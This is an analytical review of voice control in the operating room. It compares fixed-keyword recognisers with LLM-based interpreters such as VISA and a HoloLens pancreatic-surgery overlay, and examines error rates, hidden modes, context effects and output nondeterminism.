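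Recognition can also vary with the speaker. In Perrakis and colleagues' study, women repeated 18.6 commands on average and men repeated 11.7. Scherl and colleagues found a smaller gap in the cubicle, where the system recognised 79 of 130 commands in a female voice and 87 of 130 in a male one. They report the difference as statistically significant, though one this small could easily arise by chance. They found no significant difference during the real operations, where speakers chose their own volume.

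### When the wrong command runs

Whether a surgeon notices a substitution depends on where its effect appears and how closely that effect resembles the intended one. If the surgeon says "left" and the camera moves right, the mistake is obvious because the surgeon is watching the camera's picture. It can still do harm, and Allaf and colleagues warned that misrecognised commands were a potential hazard. A wrong change in gas pressure is easier to miss, since it may show up only as a number on a device nobody is looking at.

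A surgeon who asks an AR overlay to show the tumour and gets an artery will notice the error, but one who asks for the superior mesenteric vein and gets the superior mesenteric artery might not. The names differ by one word, and the two vessels run side by side near the pancreas. Colours, labels or a careful look would help. Without them, the error goes unnoticed, even though the system uses a fixed list of commands and no language model.

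Some commands change nothing visible even when they work. In *Using Gesture and Speech to Control Surgical Lighting Systems*, Zargham, Reinschluessel and colleagues (2025) developed touch-free controls for surgical lights with surgeons and assistants, using interviews, focus groups and two prototypes. Users could save a light setting under a number and load it later. If the system recognised "save position two" as "save position one", it would overwrite the first setting, and the surgeon would find out only when loading it.

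Six surgeons tested the virtual-reality prototype, which played a short sound when it carried out a command. They found this sound less useful than the one that showed the system was listening, because they could usually see the light change. Saving and loading were the exceptions. A single confirmation sound would not reveal the mix-up, because it would be the same for either position. Three of the 12 people who tried the second prototype suggested a different sound for each action.

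False activations are another difficulty, because a surgeon who has given no command isn't expecting a change. Six of the seven senior physicians whom Zargham and colleagues interviewed wanted a wake word, a phrase that makes the system start listening. The team chose "Hey, light!" after the focus groups. The wake word makes stray talk much less likely to trigger a command, but it also creates a mode. In the first version of the design, the system listened for five seconds and then went back to standby, so the same words could change the lights or do nothing, depending on when the surgeon said them.

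### What cockpit designers did

Pilots in the BAC 1-11 disliked wake words and preferred to hold down a switch while speaking. A surgeon with both hands busy can't easily do that, but other cockpit solutions are better suited to surgery.

One approach was to limit how many words the recogniser had to choose between at any moment. When Cooke's team had 106 words active at once, recognition was unacceptable. They divided the vocabulary into branches, so that after "box three", meaning the third radio, the recogniser considered only the digits that could begin a radio frequency. By the end of the trials the vocabulary had grown to 235 words, with no more than 47 active at once, and pilots' word error rates ranged from under 1% to 6%. The recogniser in the Eurofighter Typhoon, a fighter jet, also limited the number of active words. Before the jet entered production, FlightGlobal reported that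 the recogniser could hold up to 200 words, of which 25 could be active at a time, and that each pilot had to train it on the ground.

Branches reduce substitutions by adding modes. A word that works in one branch does nothing or means something else in another, so the pilot has to know which branch is active. Cooke's pilots could say "restart" at any point to leave the wrong branch.

Pilots needed feedback even when the recogniser rejected a command. At first, their only feedback was the electronic map they were controlling. When a command produced no change, they couldn't tell whether the recogniser had missed the word or the equipment behind it had failed, so the team added a small screen that displayed the recogniser's output. A surgeon can likewise see that a command has failed but may not know why, and repeating it more loudly wastes time if the recogniser isn't at fault. The Typhoon's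 designers planned spoken responses instead, which a pilot can hear without looking down.

They also kept voice control away from the most dangerous functions. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Under the Eurofighter’s Hood*, pilots can use it to change radar settings, switch displays and select targets, but not to lower the wheels or release bombs. The recognition target was above 95%, which could still mean nearly one failure in every 20 commands. The Engineer's *Fly by word* describes trials by the British defence company Qinetiq, whose system recognised 90% of commands over more than 30 hours of flying and also controlled only functions that were not critical to safety.

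It is less obvious how such a rule should classify an AR overlay. Showing or hiding a vessel moves no instrument, much like changing a cockpit display. But the surgeon may use the overlay to decide where to cut, so a wrong display could matter as much as a wrong movement.

### Remembering the words

Users also have to remember the commands on a fixed list, which was harder than Cooke expected. The pilots had chosen the words themselves, but as the vocabulary grew they began to forget the exact commands, mainly when they were busy or giving demonstrations. One asked over the intercom what he had to say to "Go Direct to Whiskey India Tango", and asking did not remind him that the command was "Go Direct Whiskey India Tango".

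The staff in Zargham and colleagues' focus groups also worried about stressful moments in surgery, and asked for commands that were as short as possible. They also wanted the system to accept several phrases for the same action. Some of the German staff preferred commands in German because familiar words are easier to remember, but others preferred English because words that people seldom use in the operating room are less likely to cause false activations.

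Surgeons can also keep the list in view. Strong, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented Reality Navigation in Craniomaxillofacial/Head and Neck Surgery*, used a HoloLens 2 in 33 operations at four hospitals. The team named every anatomical object before the operation, and the headset kept the names high in the surgeon's field of view, away from the wound. The surgeon said "show zygoma" to display the image of the cheekbone and "hide zygoma" to remove it. Because each action has its own word, repeating "show zygoma" does no harm, whereas repeating a name in Javaheri and colleagues' keyword interface can hide a vessel that has just appeared.

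The displayed list shows surgeons what they can say, but not which word the recogniser matched. Strong and colleagues report that almost all the surgeons found the interface intuitive. They give no recognition rates, and three of them helped found the company that makes the software or hold a post there.

Cooke thought that the memory problem was worst for medium-sized vocabularies, because pilots can learn a small one and are unlikely to stray outside a very large one. He suggested automatic prompts as a stopgap. In the longer term, he wanted recognisers intelligent enough to "interpret what the pilot meant".

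## How does a language model turn a surgeon's sentence into an action, and does it have modes?

LLM interpreters are an attempt to build the kind of recogniser Cooke wanted. VISA, the voice-controlled system for robotic surgery, is a good example. *Surgical Agent Orchestration Platform for Voice-directed Patient Data Interaction* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2025), another version of the VISA paper that gives the system a different name, reports results for each stage between the surgeon's voice and the picture.

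### From voice to overlay

The surgeon begins with the wake word "davinci", the name of the robot. A speech recogniser transcribes what follows and passes the text to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an LLM from Google. The LLM corrects the transcript and decides whether the result is a valid command. If it isn't, VISA goes back to listening. Otherwise, the LLM selects the agent for patient information, CT images or the 3D model. That agent then prompts the LLM to choose an action and its parameters, and ordinary software changes the picture.

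One of the test commands was "Turn on RLL", meaning the right lower lobe of the lung. The prompt includes such medical abbreviations, so the LLM can match the letters to a structure. The LLM then has to send the command to the 3D agent, which can show a still view, rotate the model, zoom in or out, or remove the model. The correct output here is a still view with the right lower lobe added, or roughly show(right lower lobe) as a function call.

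The LLM interprets the surgeon's sentence using VISA's memory of previous commands, the agents that handled them and the current display settings. When the 3D model first appears, it includes only the nodules, the lobe that contains them and the airways. The surgeon can add or remove lobes, and any later command that doesn't mention structures leaves the selection unchanged. "Show the anterior view" always turns the model to the front, but the lobes that appear depend on what the surgeon said earlier.

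### How often it worked

Park and colleagues tested 240 commands with four clear synthetic voices and data from one patient who had undergone lung surgery. They defined success in three ways. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Definition | Successful commands | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: every stage correct | 158 | 65.8% |
| Single-pass: correct action at the first attempt, even if an earlier stage failed | 214 | 89.2% |
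| Multi-pass: correct action after up to three rejections | 230 | 95.8% |

Fifty-six commands went wrong at some step, usually in the transcript, but still ended in the right action, which accounts for the gap between the strict and single-pass rates. For instance, the recogniser often transcribed "CT" as "city", and the LLM changed it back. In another case, the speaker asked for "age info" and the recogniser produced "Age in full". The correction step changed this to "Age information in full", which was still wrong, but the LLM then correctly interpreted it as a request for the patient's age. A fixed command list would probably have rejected both transcripts.

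VISA recognised the wake word "davinci" in 266 of 300 attempts and mistranscribed it in the other 34, for example as "David" or "Benchi". If wake-word failures are independent of later ones, a surgeon would get the right action on the first try about 79% of the time (0.887 for the wake word × 0.892 for the later steps). This may be optimistic, because a masked surgeon speaking near a suction pump is harder to transcribe than a synthetic newsreader voice.

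Ten commands never produced the right action. Park and colleagues attribute four of these failures to VISA rejecting the command or being unable to produce a valid one, which a surgeon would notice. Three others were requests for two actions at once, such as "Can you zoom in and rotate to the left?" The recogniser transcribed this one correctly, but the 3D agent can choose only one action at a time and has separate actions for zooming and rotating. "Move axial to the middle slice and zoom in" worked because the CT agent has a single action that covers both.

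The request "Could you reduce coronal image?" failed differently. The transcript was wrong, and the LLM corrected it and chose the CT agent, but that agent selected the wrong action and the wrong parameters. In another failure, someone asked about a "pre-existing condition" and VISA displayed the patient's other illnesses together with the current diagnosis. The extra line is harmless, but nothing in the display would show that it was a mistake.

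These results can be roughly compared with those for the fixed lists that Perrakis and colleagues tested, where repeated commands outnumbered wrong actions by more than 60 to one. VISA rejected 16 commands at least once before getting them right, and permanently rejected four more. At most six commands ended in a wrong action, so there were a little over three rejected commands for each misinterpreted one. The counts are small, and one study counted repetitions while the other counted commands. Some of the six wrong actions would also have been obvious, such as a model that doesn't rotate. Even so, wrong actions made up a much larger share of VISA's failures, as one would expect from a system that repairs bad input instead of refusing it.

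### What the checks can catch

The LLM repairs a transcript by replacing it with a plausible command. This works well when the misheard words make no sense, as with "city", but not when they form a plausible command with a different meaning. If the recogniser turned "lower lobe" into "upper lobe", the LLM would have no basis for correcting it.

The other checks between speech and action have similar limits. The table covers the kinds found in these systems, plus a basic check that a function call has the right form. Its examples are invented.

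| Check | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript correction | "Show the city views" | "Upper lobe" in place of "lower lobe" |
| Validity of the request | A request to order lunch | A valid request that the surgeon didn't make |
| Form of the function call | show(portal vain), which names no known structure | show(portal vein) when the surgeon wanted the splenic vein |
| Range of values | Lamp brightness of 300% | Brightness of 90% when the surgeon wanted 50% |
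| User permissions | A nurse requesting a surgeon's function | A surgeon's request that the LLM misread |

All of these checks compare the command or function call with what the system allows, but not with what the surgeon wanted, because the only record of that is the sentence the LLM has just interpreted. In Park and colleagues' tests, the validity check also wrongly passed three requests that VISA doesn't support.

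Restricting a language model to a fixed list of commands limits the damage a misreading can do, but doesn't make the misreading easier to spot. *Hands-Free VR* (Vazquez Fernandez, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets people speak freely in virtual reality and maps every sentence to one of 66 commands, such as select(cube, red). In a study with 22 people, it transcribed 96.7% of spoken commands correctly and mapped 97.8% of the transcripts to executable commands. But if the system misread "red" as "blue", the resulting command, select(cube, blue), would be just as executable.

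### Acting before the reply is finished

Unlike VISA, which changes pictures, SurgicalRoomAgent, the system in *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms*, is meant to control equipment, including surgical lights and endoscopes. After the wake word, a recogniser transcribes the speech and a separate module corrects medical terms by their sound. An LLM then classifies the text as a medical command or chatter, based partly on the last five exchanges. If it is a command, the main LLM writes a structured reply with a list of device tasks and a sentence for the speech synthesiser to read aloud.

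The software monitors this reply as the LLM writes it and starts the tasks as soon as the bracket closing the task list appears, while the LLM is still writing the spoken sentence. *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* puts the time saved at about 30%, though its speed figures are theoretical estimates, not measurements.

Because the system starts early, the surgeon may hear what it is going to do only after it has done it. The LLM also writes the spoken sentence without waiting for the devices, so the sentence can't include the outcome. The valve light at Three Mile Island had much the same flaw. SurgicalRoomAgent sends device updates separately, so a screen could still show the true state.

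The design has role-based permissions, an audit log and limits on values such as brightness, but it doesn't require anyone to approve an interpreted command before it runs. No user test supports the design, and the system is a prototype that has not yet gone through large clinical trials.

In one of the paper's examples, a user says "make the light brighter and then switch to the endoscope view", and the system runs these as two independent tasks at the same time, ignoring the sequence the user asked for. A misinterpretation like this could go unnoticed. It would be harmless here, but the sequence sometimes matters in an operating room.

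*A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* describes VISA inaccurately. It states that VISA uses GPT-4 to control functions of the da Vinci robot, but Park and colleagues used Gemma 3, and VISA does not move the robot. It also wrongly criticizes the VISA paper for neglecting device state. VISA has no devices to manage, and its developers describe the state of the display in detail.

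### A robot with five modes

An LLM can also switch a machine between ordinary, named modes. *Robotic ultrasound scanning platform with autonomous control, multimodal human–machine interface* (Benito, Pérez Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm that holds an ultrasound probe and searches for liver tumours. The arm has five commands, which the developers call operating modes: approach the patient, retract, manual, localise tumour and stop. In manual mode, the user guides the arm by hand. In localise tumour mode, the arm moves the probe by itself while pressing down with a constant force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water.

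Users switch modes in their own words after saying the wake word "Arturito". OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the sentence and Google's Gemini identifies the command, so "OK, let me handle the probe" starts manual mode. In 100 trials, the system identified 90% of the commands and took 2.69 seconds on average to respond. Benito and colleagues don't break down the ten failures by type. The errors were visible if the arm ignored those commands, but if it entered a different mode, the user may have been wrong about what the moving robot would do next.

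A synthetic voice responds only after the system has executed a command, so here too the feedback comes after the action. A surgeon who wrongly believes the arm is in manual mode can also discover the mistake by touch, because the arm won't move freely when pushed. A headset overlay provides no feedback by touch. The developers also included a physical safety button that is always available, which seems wise because a spoken "stop" can take nearly three seconds and depends on an internet connection. So far they have tested the robot only on an artificial liver.

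In this design, the LLM's uncertainty affects only the choice of mode. Once the arm is in a mode, it follows fixed rules, and a display could name that mode in one word. This isn't true of VISA or the system used in pancreatic surgery, where the LLM interprets each request afresh.

### Context as a mode

The difference is easier to see in symbols. A fixed command interface is a function:

a = f(u, s)

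Here u is what the user says, s is the system's state, and a is the resulting action. The states form a short list, and f never changes. In Javaheri and colleagues' keyword interface, for example, f("portal vein", hidden) = show and f("portal vein", visible) = hide. A designer could print all of f as a table.

An LLM interpreter works differently:

a ~ p(a | u, c)

The model samples the action from a probability distribution that depends on the words u and the context c. The context takes the place of s, but it can contain the patient's records, the display settings and everything the surgeon said in the last few minutes, so the table would be too large to print.

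In VISA, "zoom in" can apply to the CT scan or to the 3D model. If it applies to the scan, one CT view expands into the centre of the surgical video. If it applies to the model, the model grows to twice its size in the corner. VISA uses the last three commands to decide between the two. The histories below consist of sentences from the test set, and the readings are the ones a sensible listener would choose.

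| Last three commands | Likely reading of "zoom in" |
|---|---|
| "Show the CT views", "Sagittal minus 30", "Coronal plus 100" | The CT scan |
| "Show the 3D recon image", "Turn on RLL", "Rotate to the right" | The 3D model |
| "Show patient information", "PFT results", "Display the PFT info" | Unclear, since all three concern the patient's records |

The history of the last three commands fits Tesler's definition of a mode well, because it lasts for a while, belongs to no single object, and serves only to determine what the user's words mean. This mode has no name, and the overlay shows the images but not which of them the next "zoom in" will affect. Other parts of the context fit the definition less well. The patient's diagnosis, for instance, is there for the surgeon to look up as well as for the LLM to use.

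A mode of this kind can also end without notice, so the surgeon would have to count exchanges to predict when. VISA keeps only the last three commands, so a command about the 3D model is dropped after three questions about the patient's lung function. SurgicalRoomAgent keeps ten rounds of dialogue. If a surgeon tells it to keep the lights low whenever the endoscope is on, that instruction may no longer be in the prompt eleven exchanges later, and the same request for the endoscope would leave the lights bright.

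SurgicalRoomAgent also changes its prompt during the operation. To keep the prompt short enough for the model, it includes only the functions that suit the user's role, the connected devices and the current phase of surgery. During the incision phase, for example, it leaves out functions for suturing. The phase is a conventional mode, with a label inside the software. If the operation has moved on but the label hasn't changed, the prompt may lack the function that the LLM needs to carry out a reasonable request.

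### Is this just ordinary ambiguity?

People have always relied on context to complete requests like "zoom in." Nobody would say that a human surgical assistant has modes because "a bit closer" means different things at different moments. On this view, free-form speech relieves surgeons of tracking modes, since they can say what they want and let the machine keep track.

VISA's results give this objection some support, although VISA mostly used context correctly. Of the 80 test commands that left out the object or the verb and so relied on context, four failed even after repetition, compared with two of the 80 that stated both. A difference of two commands could easily be due to chance, and three of the four context-dependent failures were rejections, which are easy to notice.

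Surgeons can also override the context by being specific. "Axial zoom in" refers to the CT scan regardless of what came before, so p(a | u, c) hardly depends on c for sentences like this. The captain at Strasbourg could not do this, because only a separate button could change what the number he entered meant.

Raskin counted a state as a mode only when the user's attention is elsewhere, which helps show where the objection fails. A surgeon who has just scrolled through three CT slices is thinking about the CT scan, so "zoom in" isn't modal in Raskin's sense. Recent commands can settle what a new command means because they usually indicate where the surgeon's attention is. This fails when the surgeon's attention has moved without a spoken command, perhaps after a long look at the 3D model. A human assistant could see where the surgeon was looking, but VISA's memory contains only commands and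 settings. The 240 commands varied in structure, directness and wording, but Park and colleagues report no separate result for cases where the speaker's attention had moved.

Being specific also helps only if the surgeon realises that something needs specifying. A surgeon who stops to think will see that "zoom in" is incomplete, but "show the anterior view" sounds complete even though its result depends on which lobes the surgeon switched off earlier. A CT view that expands across the middle of the video is hard to overlook, while a lobe that someone switched off 20 minutes ago is easy to miss because nothing on the screen marks its absence.

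So the objection is right about much of daily use, because surgeons who speak freely have fewer modes to remember and can usually leave a wrong one with a short, specific sentence. But the modes still exist in the context, where they matter less often and are harder to see when they do. A system could reduce the problem by asking the surgeon to clarify when two interpretations are about equally likely, provided it can detect those cases.

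### The same sentence twice

The formula a ~ p(a | u, c) has another consequence, which is that the same words in the same context can produce different actions. An LLM writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every possible next token it calculates a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate actions that have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The leading candidate has a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1 and 87% at 0.5. SurgicalRoomAgent runs at 0.7, where the formula gives about 76%, so roughly one request in four would lead to a different action. The scores are invented, and a clear command should produce a much larger lead, but 0.7 is still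 an odd setting for a system that operates equipment.

VISA runs at temperature zero with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator. At temperature zero, the software picks the token with the highest score. This should produce the same output every time, but the output often varies because of the arithmetic involved.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000.4 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. An LLM performs an enormous number of such additions for each token. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch affects the order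 in which the chips add the numbers. A surgeon's request could therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the same server.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured this effect. They ran a small language model at 32,640 points in a set of texts, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 points, or 0.19%. Nothing changed when they ran the texts alone a second time, so batching caused the changes. All 62 changes happened where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, and only 4.3% of the points were that close. With a coarser number format that is common in practice, the preferred token changed at 320 points, or about 1%.

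Small error rates add up over a long answer because every token influences the ones after it. Before the same researchers trained a model to be more stable, 53.8% of its answers to school mathematics problems differed by at least one token between the two conditions. Many such differences affect only the wording. Function calls are much shorter than these answers. If a call has 20 tokens and each has a 0.19% chance of changing, about 3.7% of calls would have at least one changed token.

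That average probably overstates the risk for a clear command and understates it for an ambiguous one. After "Axial zoom in", the correct action should be so much more probable than the alternatives that rounding errors can't change the result. After a bare "zoom in" with a mixed history, the CT scan and the 3D model may be almost equally probable targets. If so, the output is least stable for the sentences that depend most on context, and a surgeon who gets a different result the second time can't tell whether the context or the arithmetic changed.

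*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports the same pattern in OpenAI's commercial models. Across thousands of requests with fixed seeds, the outputs seldom diverged, and then only at a few token positions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), however, cites experiments in which accuracy on the same set of tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

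A hospital could avoid most of this numerical variation by running the model on its own computer, one request at a time, so that other users' requests are never in the same batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found no changes when they used a more precise number format, which required roughly twice the memory and computing. The ultrasound robot can't currently use either method because it depends on Gemini and Whisper in the cloud, though its developers plan to move the models onto local machines.

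If the model's arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, the action would be a fixed function, a = g(u, c), instead of a draw from p(a | u, c). The possible values of c would still not form a short list. Hydari and Iqbal note that deployed systems in general rarely process a request twice under the same conditions, because their memory, retrieved data and surroundings change between requests. In an operation, even repeating "zoom in" changes the context, because the first "zoom in" is now one of the last three commands.

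## What happened when surgeons used both kinds of voice control?

Park and colleagues tested VISA with synthetic voices, so they could not observe whether a surgeon would notice a wrong picture. Javaheri and colleagues had working surgeons try both a keyword interface and an LLM interface, first with a manikin and then in two operations on patients.

### Two interfaces on one headset

Both interfaces ran on a HoloLens 2 with Windows speech recognition. In the keyword version, a small label appeared in the headset whenever the system recognised one of the 34 keywords. Saying a structure's name alone toggled it, but surgeons could add "on" or "off", so "portal vein on" left the vein visible whether or not it was already showing. Some keywords toggled a whole group. If the portal vein was visible and the other veins were hidden, "veins" could reasonably have shown the others or hidden the portal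 vein, and Javaheri and colleagues don't explain which it did.

Some evidence suggests that modes in the keyword version caused trouble. Javaheri (2025), in *Augmented-Reality Based Assistive Systems for Critical Medical Procedures*, a doctoral thesis on the wider project, describes 20 pancreatic operations with this version. Extra features confused the surgeons, most clearly when the developers added more detailed voice commands for the marker-tracking modes and the data panels. Javaheri gives no count and doesn't say whether surgeons forgot the words or were wrong about which tracking mode was active, and only the second would be mode confusion.

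To use the LLM version, the surgeon said "Assistant" and then spoke freely. The system listened for at least ten seconds, and longer if the surgeon was still talking, before sending the text to GPT-3.5-turbo. The prompt instructed the model to return only functions from a list, "without explanation". The prompt also contained the patient data, surgical guidelines, and example sentences with the correct function calls.

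In early tests, the model became less accurate as the conversation grew, so the developers had the system resend the whole prompt after each request. Surgeons didn't notice the resending. Earlier requests stayed in the chat, so they could still affect later ones.

A surgeon who saw a wrong result could say so and describe the right one. If the LLM recognised this as a correction, the system saved it as a new example and started a new chat. After a surgeon said "no, include the splenic vein", the correction would therefore apply from then on, but any earlier instructions would be lost with the old chat. This safeguard also works only for errors the surgeon notices.

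### Nine surgeons and a manikin

Nine surgeons with an average of 14 years' experience took part. Each stood in the lead surgeon's place at a table with a manikin. The headset drew the vessels and tumour of one of two real patients over the manikin. Each surgeon used keywords for one patient and the LLM for the other. The order, and which patient was paired with which method, varied between surgeons. Timing began once the surgeons said they could use the system.

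Experienced surgeons had advised on the six tasks, which follow the stages of a pancreatic operation.

| Task | What the surgeon had to display |
|---|---|
| 1. Kocher manoeuvre | Tumour, inferior vena cava, portal vein |
| 2. Preparing the hepatoduodenal ligament | Portal vein, hepatic artery, gastroduodenal artery |
| 3. Uncinate-first approach | Tumour, portal vein, superior mesenteric artery |
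| 4. Artery-first approach | Hepatic artery, gastroduodenal artery, coeliac trunk, superior mesenteric artery |
| 5. Tumour infiltration | Whatever the tumour has grown into |
| 6. Complex surgical decision | Whatever the surgeon should remove |

The portal vein appears in each of the first three tasks. If it stayed on the display after task 1, a surgeon who read out the three names for task 2 would have switched it off. Javaheri and colleagues don't report whether they cleared the display between tasks, or how often toggling caused an error.

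### Time and workload

The surgeons were faster with the LLM on all six tasks, even though the system spent at least ten seconds listening to each request. The gap was widest in tasks 5 and 6. Some surgeons still thought keywords were faster, and Javaheri and colleagues suspect the long listening time gave them that impression.

The surgeons also reported a lower workload with the LLM on a standard questionnaire, the NASA-RTLX. The differences in mental demand, physical demand and effort were statistically significant, but those in time pressure, frustration and the surgeons' rating of their own performance were not. On a separate usability scale, the LLM interface scored 87.8 out of 100 and the keyword interface scored 79.2, but this difference was not significant either.

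The evidence is stronger for speed than for workload. Javaheri and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. With the more usual two-tailed tests, all six time differences would still be significant, but the overall workload result would have a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Most surgeons preferred the LLM. One said that even when a patient is bleeding and a few seconds' wait is annoying, it helped to be able to ask directly for what you want to see. Another would use the LLM in an emergency but keywords in obesity surgery, where there is time to add and remove structures step by step.

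### Twenty failed attempts against four

Nine surgeons each did six tasks with both interfaces and completed all of them. They averaged 1.370 attempts per task with keywords and 1.074 with the LLM. Over 54 runs per interface, those averages imply 74 attempts in total with keywords and 58 with the LLM.

| | Keywords | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Task runs | 54 | 54 |
| Mean attempts per run | 1.370 | 1.074 |
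| Total attempts | 74 | 58 |
| Failed attempts | 20 | 4 |
| Failed attempts as a share of all attempts | 27.0% | 6.9% |
| Published error rate | 27% | 6% |
| Runs that succeeded at the first attempt | 38 to 44 | 51 |

The last row comes from the published standard deviations, which measure how much the number of attempts varied between runs. The LLM's standard deviation of 0.328 fits only one pattern, in which 51 runs took one attempt, two runs took two attempts and one run took three. Several patterns fit the keyword standard deviation of 0.784.

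The close match suggests that the group calculated the error rates by dividing failed attempts by all attempts, and shortened 6.9% to 6% instead of rounding it up to 7%. A December 2024 preprint by Javaheri and colleagues gives the same mean numbers of attempts but no error rates, so they may have calculated the rates later.

The 27% is therefore probably not a failure rate per keyword, although the published description, keywords that the system misheard or missed, makes it sound like one. Most of the tasks with named structures required three keywords. If each keyword had failed 27% of the time, all three would have worked at the first attempt in only 39% of runs (0.73³), but the surgeons succeeded at the first attempt in 70 to 81%. Assuming three keywords per task, that range implies that about 7 to 11% of keywords failed.

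The LLM's rate per attempt is not far below that. Much of the gap between 27% and 6% may therefore come from the number of separate commands a task needed, and less from how poorly the system recognized each one. The LLM still has an advantage for a surgeon who needs the whole display to be right. These estimates also depend on what counted as an attempt, which Javaheri and colleagues don't define. If surgeons could repeat a missed word within the same attempt, more words may have failed than estimated.

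The keywords were in English, and the surgeons rated their own English at just under 4 out of 5 on average. Native speakers might have had fewer failures with keywords, which would narrow the gap.

### Who decided that a task was finished?

The surgeons declared each task finished, and Javaheri and colleagues don't mention anyone else checking the display. If nobody else did, surgeons tried again only when they saw that the first attempt had failed, so the counts of 20 and four failures would include only those the surgeons noticed. But an experimenter may have checked each display without the paper mentioning it.

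Such a check would have been easy for the first four tasks. Tasks 5 and 6 named no structures because the group considered the choice subjective. They made up 18 of the 54 runs with each interface, so a third of the runs had no agreed answer to check a display against.

In those runs, the surgeon's own judgement was also a weaker check on the LLM. With keywords, a surgeon had to study the model or the CT images, decide which vessels the tumour had invaded and name them one by one, which produced a list to compare with the display. With the LLM, a surgeon could ask first and look afterwards. One surgeon preferred the LLM because there was no need to work out first what the tumour had infiltrated: "I simply asked and that showed".

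A better test would have checked the structures the LLM displayed against those surgeons chose by keyword for the same patient. The design would have allowed this because four or five surgeons would have used each interface on each patient. The group analysed the logs of requests to the LLM but did not report this comparison. Even a few mistakes would matter, because if four of the 54 LLM displays that surgeons accepted had been wrong, the interface would have made eight errors instead of four, and surgeons would have missed half of them.

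### From showing a vessel to choosing one

In task 6, one surgeon asked the LLM, "Can you show me what should be resected [cut out]?" The LLM displayed the tumour and the infiltrated veins and arteries within the resection margins, the border of tissue that surgeons remove around a tumour. Javaheri and colleagues call this decision correct but don't say who judged it.

When a surgeon asks what to resect, the software receives the same kind of function calls, such as show(portal vein), as when the surgeon lists structures by name. But only the list specifies what the display should contain. The LLM can interpret the question correctly and still give a wrong answer, because the right answer depends on the patient's anatomy and on surgical guidelines. Checking the interpretation would not catch this kind of error.

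The overlay also looks the same after both requests. A vein might be visible because the surgeon asked for it by name or because the model selected it for removal. A colleague who puts on a headset a minute later can't tell which from the picture. This could mislead someone about what the display means, although it isn't a mode in the strict sense.

The LLM based its choice on the distances and guidelines in its prompt. The distances came from a 3D model that surgeons had built from CT scans before the operation. In the 20 operations with the keyword version, Javaheri found that the virtual tumour no longer matched the real one once surgeons had freed the pancreas, because the tumour moves with the organ while the main vessels stay in place. One surgeon said this no longer mattered by then, since the real tumour was in plain view. But the distances in the LLM's prompt would also be out of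 date, so if a surgeon asked late in the operation for the vessels near the tumour, the LLM would answer based on the tumour's old position.

One example in the published prompt, "Show me the infiltrated vessels", is almost identical to task 5. Javaheri and colleagues write that they added nothing specific to the study tasks, and the published prompt is partly a template with placeholders. If the example was in the prompt the surgeons used, the LLM had already been given a way to answer task 5. The published prompt has no such example for task 6, the resection request, so that task is better evidence of what the model could do without a matching example.

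The LLM's role in these decisions also affects how to interpret the speed and workload results. In the first four tasks, surgeons did the same job with both interfaces. In the last two, the time with keywords included the surgeon's own decision, while the time with the LLM may not have, so some of the time saved may be time surgeons would otherwise have spent deciding. That is a benefit if the LLM chooses well, and it is the one Javaheri and colleagues emphasise. They write that the LLM-based system "handled the decision-making process", but say in their ethics section that the voice control did not replace the surgeon's judgement. Both can be true if surgeons review the LLM's choice as carefully as they would make their own, but the study did not measure this.

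Surgeons act on what the overlay shows. In one of the 20 operations that Javaheri describes, the team didn't know where the most important artery was. The chief surgeon pointed to its position on the overlay, and the team dissected along that line and found the artery exactly there. They would presumably have trusted a wrong overlay too.

### The transcript and the "OK"

During the manikin study, a panel in the headset showed the surgeon's words as the recogniser transcribed them. The developers included it so that surgeons could correct misheard words, but when surgeons tried to do this in the middle of a request, the LLM became less accurate. It could usually work out the intended word as if the misheard one were a typing error, but the corrections made the whole sentence harder to interpret. One surgeon thought it was safer to say less, because shorter requests leave fewer words to mishear.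 That makes sense with keywords, but it gives an LLM less context for interpreting the request.

The label in the keyword interface also showed what the system had recognised, but Javaheri and colleagues report no similar trouble with it, probably because a recognised keyword determines the action, so a wrong word on the label means a wrong action. With an LLM, a wrong word may do no harm, and a perfect transcript can still lead to the wrong display. The surgeons seem to have read the panel as if they were still using keywords.

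The group removed the panel before the operations. Instead, the system played an "OK" when it received a request and asked the surgeon to rephrase if the LLM returned no valid function. It also sent each request after one and a half seconds of silence, rather than listening for at least ten seconds.

The "OK" confirms only that a request has arrived, and it sounds the same whether the LLM then shows four vessels or three. A surgeon used to talking to people could easily take it to mean "understood". The request to rephrase doesn't help with a plausible mistake either, because the LLM has still returned a valid function.

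After the operation with the LLM, one surgeon was glad the panel was gone and thought the system worked even better: "I didn't see what the system understands so I didn't worry much". The relief may have been justified, because many of the errors in the transcript were harmless. But the panel was also the only place where a surgeon could see, before the overlay changed, that the recogniser had turned "vein" into "artery". The group did not measure either effect. They changed the panel, the sound and the waiting time together, and the surgeon had used the system before, so it is hard to know what made the difference.

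### Two operations

Two surgeons from the manikin study wore the headsets in two operations to remove pancreatic tumours at a hospital in Saarbrücken. They used keywords in one operation and the LLM in the other. They could switch if needed but kept to the assigned interface throughout. A researcher watched and took notes, and the group interviewed the surgeons afterwards.

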